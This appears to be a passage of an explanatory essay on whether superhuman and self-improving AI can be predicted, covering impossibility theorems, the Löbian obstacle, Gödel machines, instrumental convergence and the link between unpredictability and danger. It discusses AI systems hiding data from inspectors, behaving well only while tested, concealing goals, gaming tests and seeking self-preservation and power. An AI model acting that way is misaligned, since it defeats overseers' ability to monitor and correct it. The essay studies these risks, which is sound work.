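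This simple argument covers players who consider only their immediate payoff, and the economist James Jordan had already made a similar one. Foster and Young extended the result to players who plan ahead, whatever method they use to learn. Their theorem requires a game of pure conflict between two players, apart from small random differences in what each outcome is worth to them. Every equilibrium must involve randomising over all the available actions, and the players must learn only from each other's actions. Under these conditions, with probability one, at least one player's predictions never become reliably accurate. According to the published abstract, the predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", which could be small.

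This unpredictability can arise even when neither player is cleverer than the other. The theorem matters most for an AI system that is trying to evade the people watching it. However, those people may have more evidence than its past actions, because they can read its code, run copies of it and look at records of its reasoning. Players can also learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using.

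People can still defend against an opponent they cannot predict. Suppose an AI system hides stolen data on one of two servers each day, and an inspector has time to search only one. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin that the AI cannot see, she finds the data half the time, however intelligent the AI is. Even in the game with the treats, an outside observer may see stable long-run averages that the players' daily predictions do not capture.

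### All programs and particular programs

The main objection to using these theorems in the argument is that none of them is about intelligence. Rice's theorem applies to a payroll program as much as to a superintelligence, so if it made the superintelligence unpredictable, it would make the payroll program unpredictable too. Yet an accountant can be very sure what her payroll program will do.

The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but it leaves open whether someone can understand a particular one. Engineers routinely prove that particular programs do what they should. They write the program and the proof together, or they use a restricted language in which certain errors cannot occur. If a program has few enough possible states, software can check them all.

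They can also accept some false alarms. A checker could reject every program that contains an instruction to send email. Any program that passed and had no other way to send email would never send any. The checker would also reject some harmless programs, such as one that never reaches its email instruction. Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that never wrongly passes or wrongly rejects any program.

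Even people who rely on such theorems accept that the theorems have limits. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected dozens of impossibility results that might apply to AI, including Rice's theorem and Foster and Young's. They found that some were too specific or rested on hidden assumptions. In their table, they query the definition of "superhuman" in Yampolskiy's own proof that superhuman AI is unpredictable.

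Irreducibility also allows some prediction, because forecasters seldom need every detail. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, by Israeli and Goldenfeld, tested this on the 256 simplest cellular automata, in which each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a simpler rule that would correctly predict how the blocks changed. They found a rule for 240 of the 256 automata, though in many cases it was as complex as the original.

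Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and recorded only whether all three cells were 1. These blocks exactly follow rule 128, under which a block is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 in the previous round. An unbroken run of 1s therefore loses one block at each end every round. Each round covers three steps of the original automaton, so a run of 100 blocks disappears after 50 rounds, or 150 steps. This can be predicted without simulating the random-looking details.

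However, nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, rule 110, which can carry out any computation, was the only one of the 256 automata with such a proof. They found a predictable large-scale description of rule 110, but it was trivial. It records only whether the pattern 01010 is present, and because that pattern can appear only in the starting row, the description is blank from the first step onwards. They failed to simplify 16 of the automata, and didn't know whether a more powerful computer would have succeeded.

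Their other example is artificial but more useful. Every cell has both a letter and a digit, and the letters follow rule 110 while the digits follow rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but anyone can predict the digits. An irreducible system can therefore have simple, important features that people can forecast, but a forecast is useful only if it covers the features they need to know.

### What the theorems still add

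Rice's theorem rules out a universal safety test, meaning software that takes any AI system and always gives the correct verdict. A regulator can instead require developers to build systems in a form that people can check, or accept a test that is sometimes wrong. Today's large models are not in a form that people can check, because training produces billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "harmless" to check them against.

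The theorem also matters more for systems that can write and run their own code. A language model produces each word with a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the calculation always finishes. But an agent that can run any program it writes could in principle do anything a program can do. Predicting its behavior can then be as hard as predicting the behavior of an arbitrary program, unless its developers restrict what it can run.

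Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits on proof rule out 100% guarantees of security. This is not true of every system, since the email checker's guarantee holds. It is more plausible for an agent that can run any code and access the internet.

The general problem also arises in self-improvement, because an AI that searches all possible programs for a better version of itself has to judge programs that nobody designed to be easy to judge. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always determine whether a change to such a system is an improvement. A self-improving AI must therefore limit its search to changes it can evaluate, or accept that some of its evaluations will be wrong.

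### Approving a successor without knowing its actions

An AI that cannot predict its successor's decisions has to approve the successor's design on more general grounds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which introduces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this Vingean reflection, meaning reliable reasoning about future versions of oneself that may be far more intelligent.

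People managed something similar with Deep Blue. *Vingean reflection* explains that Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe that the search was aimed at winning and was effective.

According to Arbital, researchers formalize such general grounds by mentioning the successor's actions only inside quantifiers (phrases such as "for every"). The AI may use the statement "for every action the successor takes, that action is safe", but not a statement such as "the successor will sell its shares on Tuesday, and that is safe", which it could know only by predicting the successor in detail.

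### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that act only on proof. They wanted agents whose good properties would carry over from each generation to the next, and called them tiling agents because the properties would repeat like tiles on a floor. They found that a theorem proved by the logician Martin Löb in the 1950s is an obstacle to designing such agents.

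The difficulty is easiest to see by comparison with a person. An accountant who signs only accounts she has checked wants to hire an equally careful deputy. She reasons that he will sign only what he has checked, so whatever he signs will be correct. A proof-based agent cannot take the last part of this step:

1. The agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a smarter successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system T.
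3. It cannot foresee the successor's actions, so it must prove that every action the successor takes will be safe.
4. It can prove that the successor will act only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe.
5. To conclude that the action really is safe, it also needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe".
6. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this principle for a particular action only if T can already prove that the action is safe.
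7. If T could prove the principle for every action, T could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

So the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though it trusts that reasoning enough to act on it.

Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X". Adding the assumption that X is false gives a larger system, which can prove that T does not prove X, because otherwise X would be true. But T does not prove X exactly when the larger system is consistent, so the larger system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Assuming that X is false therefore leads to a contradiction in T, so T proves X.

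The agent could still approve a successor that used a weaker system, if T could prove that everything the weaker system proves about safety is true. That successor would then need an even weaker system for its own successor. Each generation could prove less than the one before, which is a poor basis for self-improvement.

The obstacle shows only that an agent cannot use the obvious method to pass one very strict standard of approval to its successor without weakening it. It does not make smarter successors dangerous or impossible to build. Human engineers do not base all their behaviour on formal proof, and MIRI thinks real agents in general are unlikely to, although it describes proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning.

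### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed a system that would improve itself entirely by proof. The Gödel machine has one program that solves problems and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and a utility function that measures how well it is doing.

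The searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now will produce more utility than leaving the machine as it is. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches to the new code, which can replace any part of the machine, including the searcher.

This test is strict because a machine that doesn't rewrite itself now can keep looking for a better rewrite. Suppose one rewrite would raise performance by 5% but prevent the machine from finding a later one worth 50%. If waiting is worth more, there is no valid proof that the machine should switch now. Schmidhuber uses this reasoning to show that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources.

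The guarantee depends on how accurate and complete the axioms are. If they leave out power cuts, for example, a proof that a rewrite is useful will leave them out too. The machine must also ignore any improvement that it cannot prove is useful, and Schmidhuber notes that in some contrived environments it could never prove that any rewrite was worthwhile. A proof about a new searcher may also run into Löb's obstacle if it relies on whatever the new searcher proves being true.

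Schmidhuber argued that these limits "should not worry us", because humans can't do much either without proof that a change is useful. The history of AI suggests that humans can. Developers adopted the transformer without such proof, because it performed better in experiments. A machine that required proof would probably have missed most of the improvements behind today's systems.

### Probability instead of proof

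An agent that needs only a high probability of success, rather than a proof, may avoid Löb's obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties, and Demski and colleagues sketch some first results on that question.

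An agent can plan all its responses at once by choosing whatever it would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation it would face. If its rewards depend only on how it behaves, and not on how it thinks, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any plan that includes self-modification, another plan without it produces the same outward behaviour and does equally well.

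Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying", because an agent that has planned everything in advance never has to trust a later decision it can't foresee. They give another proof for an agent that makes its decisions one at a time, but that proof assumes more or less directly that the agent thinks its own decisions are good. Their model also covers only changes that fix the agent's response to a particular situation in advance, so it is relevant to whether an agent would keep its present character, but hardly to whether it could trust a much smarter successor.

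*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a way for a reasoner to trust its own later beliefs. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It revises these probabilities as it computes more, so its later ones are better informed. For example, it might give a 10% chance that a distant digit of pi is 7, then move to 0% or 100% after calculating the digit.

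If a logical inductor considers a statement unlikely but is told that its future self will give the statement a probability above 95%, it will raise its own probability to at least 95%. This is roughly the step that the proof-based agent could not take. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that a logical inductor does not expect its future beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction overall.

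Self-reference still causes some problems. One example is the sentence "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". A future probability of 0.5 or more would make the sentence false, and a lower one would make it true. A logical inductor handles this because its trust in its future beliefs depends only on approximate knowledge of them. It assigns the sentence a very low probability given that the future probability will be exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 given only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5.

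This is progress on the logical problem, but it falls far short of what a system would need to approve a successor. The theorem covers a future self that runs the same algorithm for longer, whereas a successor may have a new design. It is also only about beliefs, and a successor with excellent beliefs could still have different aims. The theorem's guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes.

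### Systems that test their successors

Today's self-improving systems have mostly given up on proof. Some have kept Gödel's name, but as Zhang and colleagues describe, they use statistical tests to decide which changes to keep:

- The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code that organises its work, keeps an archive of the resulting agents, and relies on outside benchmarks to judge them.
- The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's whole line of descendants will do, since an agent with a mediocre score may lead to better ones.
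- The Red Queen Gödel Machine also changes the evaluators, so that the tests develop along with the agents.

Testing lets these systems adopt improvements that nobody could prove to be improvements, but it also makes them depend on the tests, most of which come from people. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models without reliable outside feedback often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

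### What testing cannot guarantee

Tests can show how often a successor fails, but only in situations like the ones tested. Suppose a successor completes 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without a serious failure. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a system with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time. If it did a million similar tasks a day, it could have 3,000 serious failures daily. Even a very low rate might be too high for a failure that could happen only once, such as permanently losing control of the system, and nobody can measure that rate by letting the failure happen.

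In its real work, the successor may also face situations that did not exist during testing, some of them caused by its own actions. If it can tell when it is being tested, it could behave well until the test is over. More test questions of the same kind would not reveal either problem.

Choosing the highest scorer adds another error. If 100 candidate successors are all exactly as good as the present system, and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer will typically appear about 5 points better than the present system. Retesting it on new tasks would expose the mistake, but a system that keeps reusing the same benchmark could repeat it for many generations.

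Errors can also build up over generations. If each decision to approve a successor has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 61% for 50 decisions and about 37% for 100. The real odds could be better, because later tests might catch some earlier mistakes, or worse, because a mistake that damages the evaluator makes later mistakes more likely.

Liu and colleagues warn that the criteria a system uses to judge its changes may differ from what its developers want. For example, a coding agent scored on whether its programs pass tests may learn to pass them without fixing the bug. They also point out that a series of better agents does not show that the system is getting better at producing improvements, because a fixed procedure could have produced them all. To test that, researchers would have to compare how much improvement each generation can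 produce from the same starting point with the same resources.

Developers may return to formal proof for checking some properties of a successor. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that systems should be allowed to modify themselves only if each modification comes with a proof that it preserves certain properties. This is more practical than it used to be because verification tools have improved and language models can help write proofs. A system could then test whether a successor was more capable, and require a proof that the successor could never alter its own access permissions. Such a proof would hold for every input the successor might receive, including ones no tester had thought of. But it would cover only properties that someone had defined exactly, and no one has yet exactly defined what it means for a system to do what its developers would want.

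## What remains predictable about a superhuman system

People might still know roughly how things will turn out even if they cannot predict a system's actions or prove that its successors are safe. For example, a visitor to a strange city who asks a taxi driver to take her to the airport does not know which streets the driver will use. An expert may take back streets she would never have considered, while a novice keeps to the main roads and sometimes gets lost. She can be more confident of reaching the airport with the expert, even though the novice's route is easier to predict.

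As an agent becomes more capable, people become less confident of its exact actions and more confident of the final outcome. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty. In chess, a larger rating gap makes the result easier to predict, but makes the stronger player's moves harder for the weaker player to predict. The term is named after Vinge, but the idea contradicts his prediction horizon, since he expected a greater mind to make everything after its arrival harder to foresee.

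The visitor's confidence depends on knowing where the driver is trying to go. If he has a destination of his own, his skill makes him more likely to reach it but doesn't help her work out where it is. As with the vet, unpredictable actions imply unforeseeable outcomes only if people don't know the system's aims.

Knowing a system's goal is enough to predict only part of the outcome. A spectator can be confident that a much stronger chess program will win without knowing which pieces will be left on the board. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living person because this is the fastest way to test its drugs. Someone who knew the goal could have predicted the cure without foreseeing the harm done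 to find it.

### Vinge's critics

Vinge's considered position was weaker than his image of an opaque wall suggests. In September 1998, Hanson organised an email discussion of the 1993 essay. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, restated the claim as one about progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". In the same discussion, the cryptographer Hal Finney (1998) pointed out that even if people were like ants beside superhuman minds, ants can predict some of what humans do.

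*A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) also reprints longer comments that Hanson had invited, including one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who objected that unpredictability is a very strong claim. Taken literally, it means that nobody can know anything useful about the world after the singularity. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because no present action would have foreseeable consequences. This implication doesn't show that the claim is false.

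The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people can predict something about the future whenever they have grounds for thinking some possibilities more likely than others, as they did before Bill Clinton beat Bob Dole in the 1996 presidential election. Even ruling out some possibilities is useful, and Nielsen thought that the laws of physics rule out a good deal. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so such signals are almost certainly impossible. A superintelligence switched on at the start of 2030 could not affect the nearest star beyond the sun before 2034, whatever its goals.

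People can sometimes discover such limits without any new experiments. In 1982, physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. If two people exchange a secret key using suitably prepared particles of light, no spy, however intelligent, can copy the particles unnoticed. But a spy might find a flaw in the equipment or bribe one of the two people. Physical limits tend to exclude particular methods rather than results, so they are not enough to predict who will be in charge in a century.

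### Reading the outcome from the makers' values

Bostrom thought that people could do more than rule out possibilities. He reasoned that humans will create the first superintelligences and should therefore be able to influence their values. The systems could then use very advanced technology to reshape the world to suit those values. A forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out which state of the world would best satisfy each one. Bostrom's "track hypothesis" was that the world would settle into one of these states. If so, forecasters could predict what a superintelligence will do by studying the people who build it.

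He also saw how this could fail. The makers might give the system the wrong values by mistake, or choose a value without being able to tell what would satisfy it. If the aim were to maximize pleasure, for example, nobody knows what the universe would have to look like to achieve it. The makers may also not have one set of values to pass on, since a company's founders, staff, customers and regulators want different things.

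Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct a mistake in a system's values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent values for its own sake). A superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a particular island. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce.

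Bostrom suggested two other ways to predict a superintelligence. If it began as a faithful copy of a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. It might also have good reasons to take certain steps whatever its goal, so predicting those steps might not require knowing the goal.

### Steps that serve almost any goal

Arbital gives the example of people who find a giant alien machine. They might recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. People can therefore sometimes be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals.

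The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this kind of reasoning to argue that self-improvement makes a system more predictable. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he asked whether people could still predict a system's behaviour after many generations of changes. He concluded that self-improving systems converge on the rational decision-making described in economics textbooks, and develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. *The basic AI drives* (2008) described such drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so the forecast depends on what the designers do.

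Bostrom turned this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Some things, such as survival, resources and keeping its present goals, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thought such predictions become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help.

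Critics object that a means can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing, because that also depends on what the agent would have to give up, given everything else it wants. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that being a billionaire might help with many of a person's aims, but most people don't try to become one because it would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. If a system's only goal were to bring someone milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would just delay the milk.

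Several researchers have tried to settle the question mathematically by working out what most possible goals would favour. The best-known theorems come from Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In a simplified version, an agent can either shut itself down or enter a room with three places where it could stay for good. It cares only about where it ends up, and it values the four final states differently. If each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, entering the room is the better choice three-quarters of the time. Most goals therefore favour keeping options open. According to an appendix, however, the action that gives an agent more power is not always more likely to be its best action.

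Thorstad replies with a modified example, in which the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of nine harmless states, such as counting different flocks of sheep, which the agent can never leave. Nine of the twelve final states are now in Dreamland, so by the same count an agent would do best by entering it under three-quarters of goals. A defender could say that a sensible agent would see the nine states as much the same, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do. This is a strong objection to counting states, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that an agent can do little for its goals once it is switched off.

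Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more modest version of the thesis. The paper measures an agent's power by the range of results it could bring about, and assumes complete ignorance of its goals. If one option makes possible everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can always identify the option such an agent is more likely to choose in these cases.

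The proof compares two kinds of power. With ten possible outcomes, an agent with a veto can exclude one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. An agent with a boost can raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine with about 8% each. The better option depends on how many outcomes the agent likes:

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | Chance of a good outcome with the boost |
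|---|---|---|
| Likes nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Likes one of the ten outcomes | 11% | 25% |

The instrumental convergence thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve its goals at least as well as it could from any other position, so almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek such power if doing so involves little enough risk and sacrifice. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and closes off other options.

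Gallow also assumed random desires and found only three biases. A rational agent would tend to leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires, and to choose acts that give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-enhancement or acquiring resources. Even these three biases may be slight, because he counts an act as favoured if the agent is more likely to choose it than if it picked at random. With five options, a 21% chance would qualify. A forecaster who knows nothing else should take such a bias into account, but it justifies much less confidence than a chess spectator can have.

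### Competition between systems

Competition might make a group of systems predictable even if nobody knew their individual goals. In the 1998 comments, Bostrom suggested that if many independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. A company that wastes money tends to lose business to one that doesn't, whatever its owners care about, and the same could be true of AI systems.

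Max More, a philosopher who also commented on Vinge's essay, used economics to predict gradual change. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. This argument is persuasive for a single system in a world that humans still run, but less so for millions of copies that could do most of the companies' work themselves.

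Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, built an economic model of such competition. Profit-seeking firms use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI. Some machines distort production in favour of machines, and these can displace the ones that produce efficiently for people. If the AI systems are not perfectly transparent, the model's only stable outcome is one where consumption falls to catastrophic levels. The model therefore predicts an outcome without predicting any particular machine's decisions. But the prediction depends on the model's assumptions about competition and transparency, and knowing the stable outcome is not enough to work out how long an economy would take to reach it.

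Arguments from competition also require a system to have rivals. A single dominant system could waste resources for a very long time without losing them to a rival, and Tarsney's version of instrumental convergence predicts the most about this kind of system. A forecaster who does not know whether power will be concentrated or widely spread therefore does not know which of the two methods to rely on.

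### What past behaviour implies about new situations

People can also try to infer a system's goal by watching it. Arbital suggests that if all of an agent's past actions led to the same kind of result, observers can guess that this result is its goal and expect more of it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far such inferences can go. They assume that an agent chooses whatever it expects to score best, and that it correctly understands the effects of its decisions in the environment where people observed it. They then ask whether observers can rule out any of its possible decisions in a new environment.

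One example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. In the original data, 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure. Among those patients, treatment A always works and treatment B works half the time. A hospital wants to use the system for patients taking a second drug, which brings everyone to that blood pressure.

Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at the new blood pressure, so observers cannot tell what the system believes about them:

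- If it believes that only treatment A would work for them, it expects A to cure 100% of all patients and B to cure 20%.
- If it believes that only treatment B would work for them, it expects A to cure 40% and B to cure 80%.

Its estimate of A's advantage could therefore be anywhere from minus 40 to plus 80 percentage points, so observers cannot rule out either treatment. They could rule out B if more than two-thirds of the original patients had had that blood pressure, because A would come out ahead even on the assumptions most favourable to B. Prediction is therefore possible when the new situation is mostly like ones observers have already seen.

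Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent in several environments can narrow the range further. They also prove that if the agent knows something has changed, but the nature of the change is completely unspecified, then its past behaviour does not rule out any decision, however much data there is from the old environment.

These results assume that observers know what the agent is trying to maximise. Suppose instead that the system pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of the cases the doctors count as successes. The possible advantage of treatment A then ranges from minus 64 to plus 82 points. If observers know nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, they can infer nothing, because the range is minus 100 to plus 100 points.

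The theorems limit what anyone can learn from behaviour alone. Someone who also knows how an agent represents cause and effect can predict its behaviour better, and Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of this kind narrows the range. The results therefore support examining a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour, though large models are still hard to interpret.

### When nobody wrote the goal down

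Developers train today's leading systems until they behave well on many tasks. They do not write in a final goal, so whatever goals a system has are a product of that training. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to value collecting keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. The two goals had led to much the same behaviour during training, so even perfect performance could not have shown which one the agent had.

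Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about advanced systems from such simple cases, because more capable systems learn from a much wider range of situations, which leaves fewer wrong goals that fit them all. Bellot and colleagues' result about multiple environments gives this some support. Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but weaker evidence about what it would do. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system can understand a value without sharing it, so a system with a different goal might give the same answer.

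A self-improving system is also likely to reach situations unlike any in its training, partly because it will invent new things to do. This makes the problem of an unspecified change more serious. But people would usually know something about the system's goals. Gallow mentions that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than any other particular thing. People could therefore probably know more about a trained system than theorems about random goals suggest.

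The goal might also change from one round of improvement to the next. Bostrom argued that agents have a strong reason to prevent this, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. But he noted that an agent might change its goals in some cases, such as to win the trust of trading partners or to drop part of a complicated goal that takes too many resources to store.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the general argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, not to preserve those goals, so an agent that abandons a goal is no longer required to pursue it. This may show that giving up a goal is not irrational, but an agent that plans ahead could still foresee that the change would make its present goal less likely to be achieved. It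 would then have a reason to avoid the change, as Gallow's result on preserving desires suggests.

An AI that tries to preserve its goal may still fail. If it trains its successor in much the way that people trained it, it may, like them, be unable to tell exactly which goal the successor has learned. Goals could then drift over several generations without any person or AI intending it.

A simple calculation shows how uncertainty about a system's goal affects a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the goal is outcome X and a 30% chance that it is outcome Y. If the system fails, the world stays as it is.

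| Chance that the system achieves its goal | World stays as it is | Outcome X | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 99% | 1% | 69% | 30% |

The forecaster's best guess is 90% likely to be right about the weakest system, 50% about the middle one and 69% about the strongest. More capability makes the outcome harder to predict at first and easier later, but the forecaster can never be more than 70% sure of X, however capable the system becomes. If each round of self-improvement also had an independent 5% chance of permanently replacing the goal, the chance that the system still had X as its goal after ten rounds would be about 42%.

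Under Vingean uncertainty, forecasters can be highly confident about outcomes only when they are already confident about the system's goal. Otherwise, they can mostly make conditional predictions, such as "if its goal is X, it will probably achieve X", and point to some physical limits and a few weak tendencies. They can also be fairly sure that a very capable system whose goal involves changing the world will change it.

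This ignorance is different from a weaker mind's inability to follow a stronger one. The agent that collected keys was far less intelligent than its makers, yet they could not have told from its training record what it had learned to value. Better testing and inspection could therefore make outcomes more predictable even if we still could not predict individual actions. Superior intelligence makes this harder mainly because a system whose goals people would reject has a reason to hide them, and a more capable system would probably hide them better.

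## Whether unpredictable means dangerous

If nobody can be sure of a superintelligence's goals, building one may end in catastrophe. This is hard to deny, but it says little, because almost anything may end in catastrophe. Three arguments try to connect ignorance with danger more closely:

- Most possible outcomes are bad for humans, so one that nobody foresaw is probably bad.
- Safety methods depend on anticipating what a system will do, so they fail when nobody can.
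- Change will be too fast for people to notice their mistakes and correct them.

### Counting possible outcomes

People need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and most ways of arranging the matter on Earth would provide none of these. If a superintelligence rearranged the world at random, it would almost certainly kill everyone.

But neither the system nor its makers would choose at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet a reader can expect an unfamiliar novel to make sense, even if she could not predict any of its sentences, because a writer chose the words. Developers likewise train their systems towards behaviour they want. They may fail, but how often they fail depends on the training, not on how many lifeless worlds physics allows.

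As Thorstad's Dreamland example showed, counting possibilities also gives different answers depending on how one divides them. A forecaster who gives every listed outcome an equal chance can lower the estimated risk of extinction from 50% to 1% by replacing "survival" with 99 varieties of survival, without learning anything about AI.

Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Suppose astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or colonise Venus. One could list a hundred such possibilities, only one of which is that they kill everyone, but that would not mean the risk is 1%. Alexander thinks that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but even this depends on how the possibilities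 are divided. "The aliens are friendly" gets 50% if the alternative is that they are unfriendly, but 33% if the alternatives are that they are hostile or indifferent.

Historical comparisons are inconclusive too. Alexander notes that people have made about a hundred major inventions since farming began and none wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also says that a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human-like one about a dozen times and wiped it out every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. The species comparison is weaker than it looks, because a species that gradually evolves into another isn't really wiped out by it. The comparison with inventions is also imperfect, since no earlier invention could make plans.

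A chess player who takes advice from a much stronger program can't predict its moves, but she is glad to have it. If her opponent has the program instead, she still can't predict its moves, and she loses. The moves are equally unpredictable in both games, so the danger to her depends entirely on which player the program is helping.

An argument for expecting harm needs evidence about the system's goals. Instrumental convergence would be evidence of this kind, but it is itself a prediction about superhuman systems, so anyone who relies on it cannot also claim that nothing about such systems can be predicted.

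### Uncertainty for optimists and pessimists

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks unpredictability is a reason to worry less about extinction. In an essay that The Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he wrote that almost no living Americans have experienced truly radical technological change. Nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow, and he thought nobody could foresee the results of AI either. He saw extinction as one distant possibility among many. He also suspected that people talk themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe how everything ends than how a complicated future would work. According to Daily Nous (2023), he was criticizing people who made broad judgements that AI would turn out well or badly.

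Cowen has a good case against confident forecasts of doom. Someone who says that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence will do cannot also be 99% sure that it will kill everyone, unless she has an argument that doesn't depend on the details of what the system does. Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply one by comparing humanity to a weak chess player facing a strong opponent, who knows she will lose but not how. But this comparison assumes that the system's goals conflict with ours, as a chess opponent's do.

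However, Cowen concluded that "we should take the plunge", which does not follow from ignorance either. Alexander calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen* pointed out that radical uncertainty about safety should make optimists more pessimistic as well as pessimists more optimistic. Cowen's remark about destruction also somewhat weakens his case. If it is easier to destroy than to create, the pessimists' stories may be easy to tell partly because there are more ways for them to come true.

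A moderate probability of extinction would justify a great deal of caution. A passenger who thinks a plane has a 1% chance of crashing will not board it, though she expects it to land safely. But she needs some reason to think the chance is that high. If the mere possibility of disaster were enough to justify caution, it would also count against refusing to build AI, since the world might then suffer a pandemic that AI could have stopped.

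### Safety methods that need foresight

Testers can check only the situations they think of. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give examples from systems that were far from superhuman. The developers of an early Bing chatbot evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and it behaved erratically in longer ones. Epic's tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its results in testing relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

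Some protections don't require anyone to predict the cause of a problem. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, the authorities introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. A circuit breaker works whether the cause is a rumour, a bug or a strategy that no human has thought of. Limiting what a system can access and keeping it on a network with no internet connection work in a similar way.

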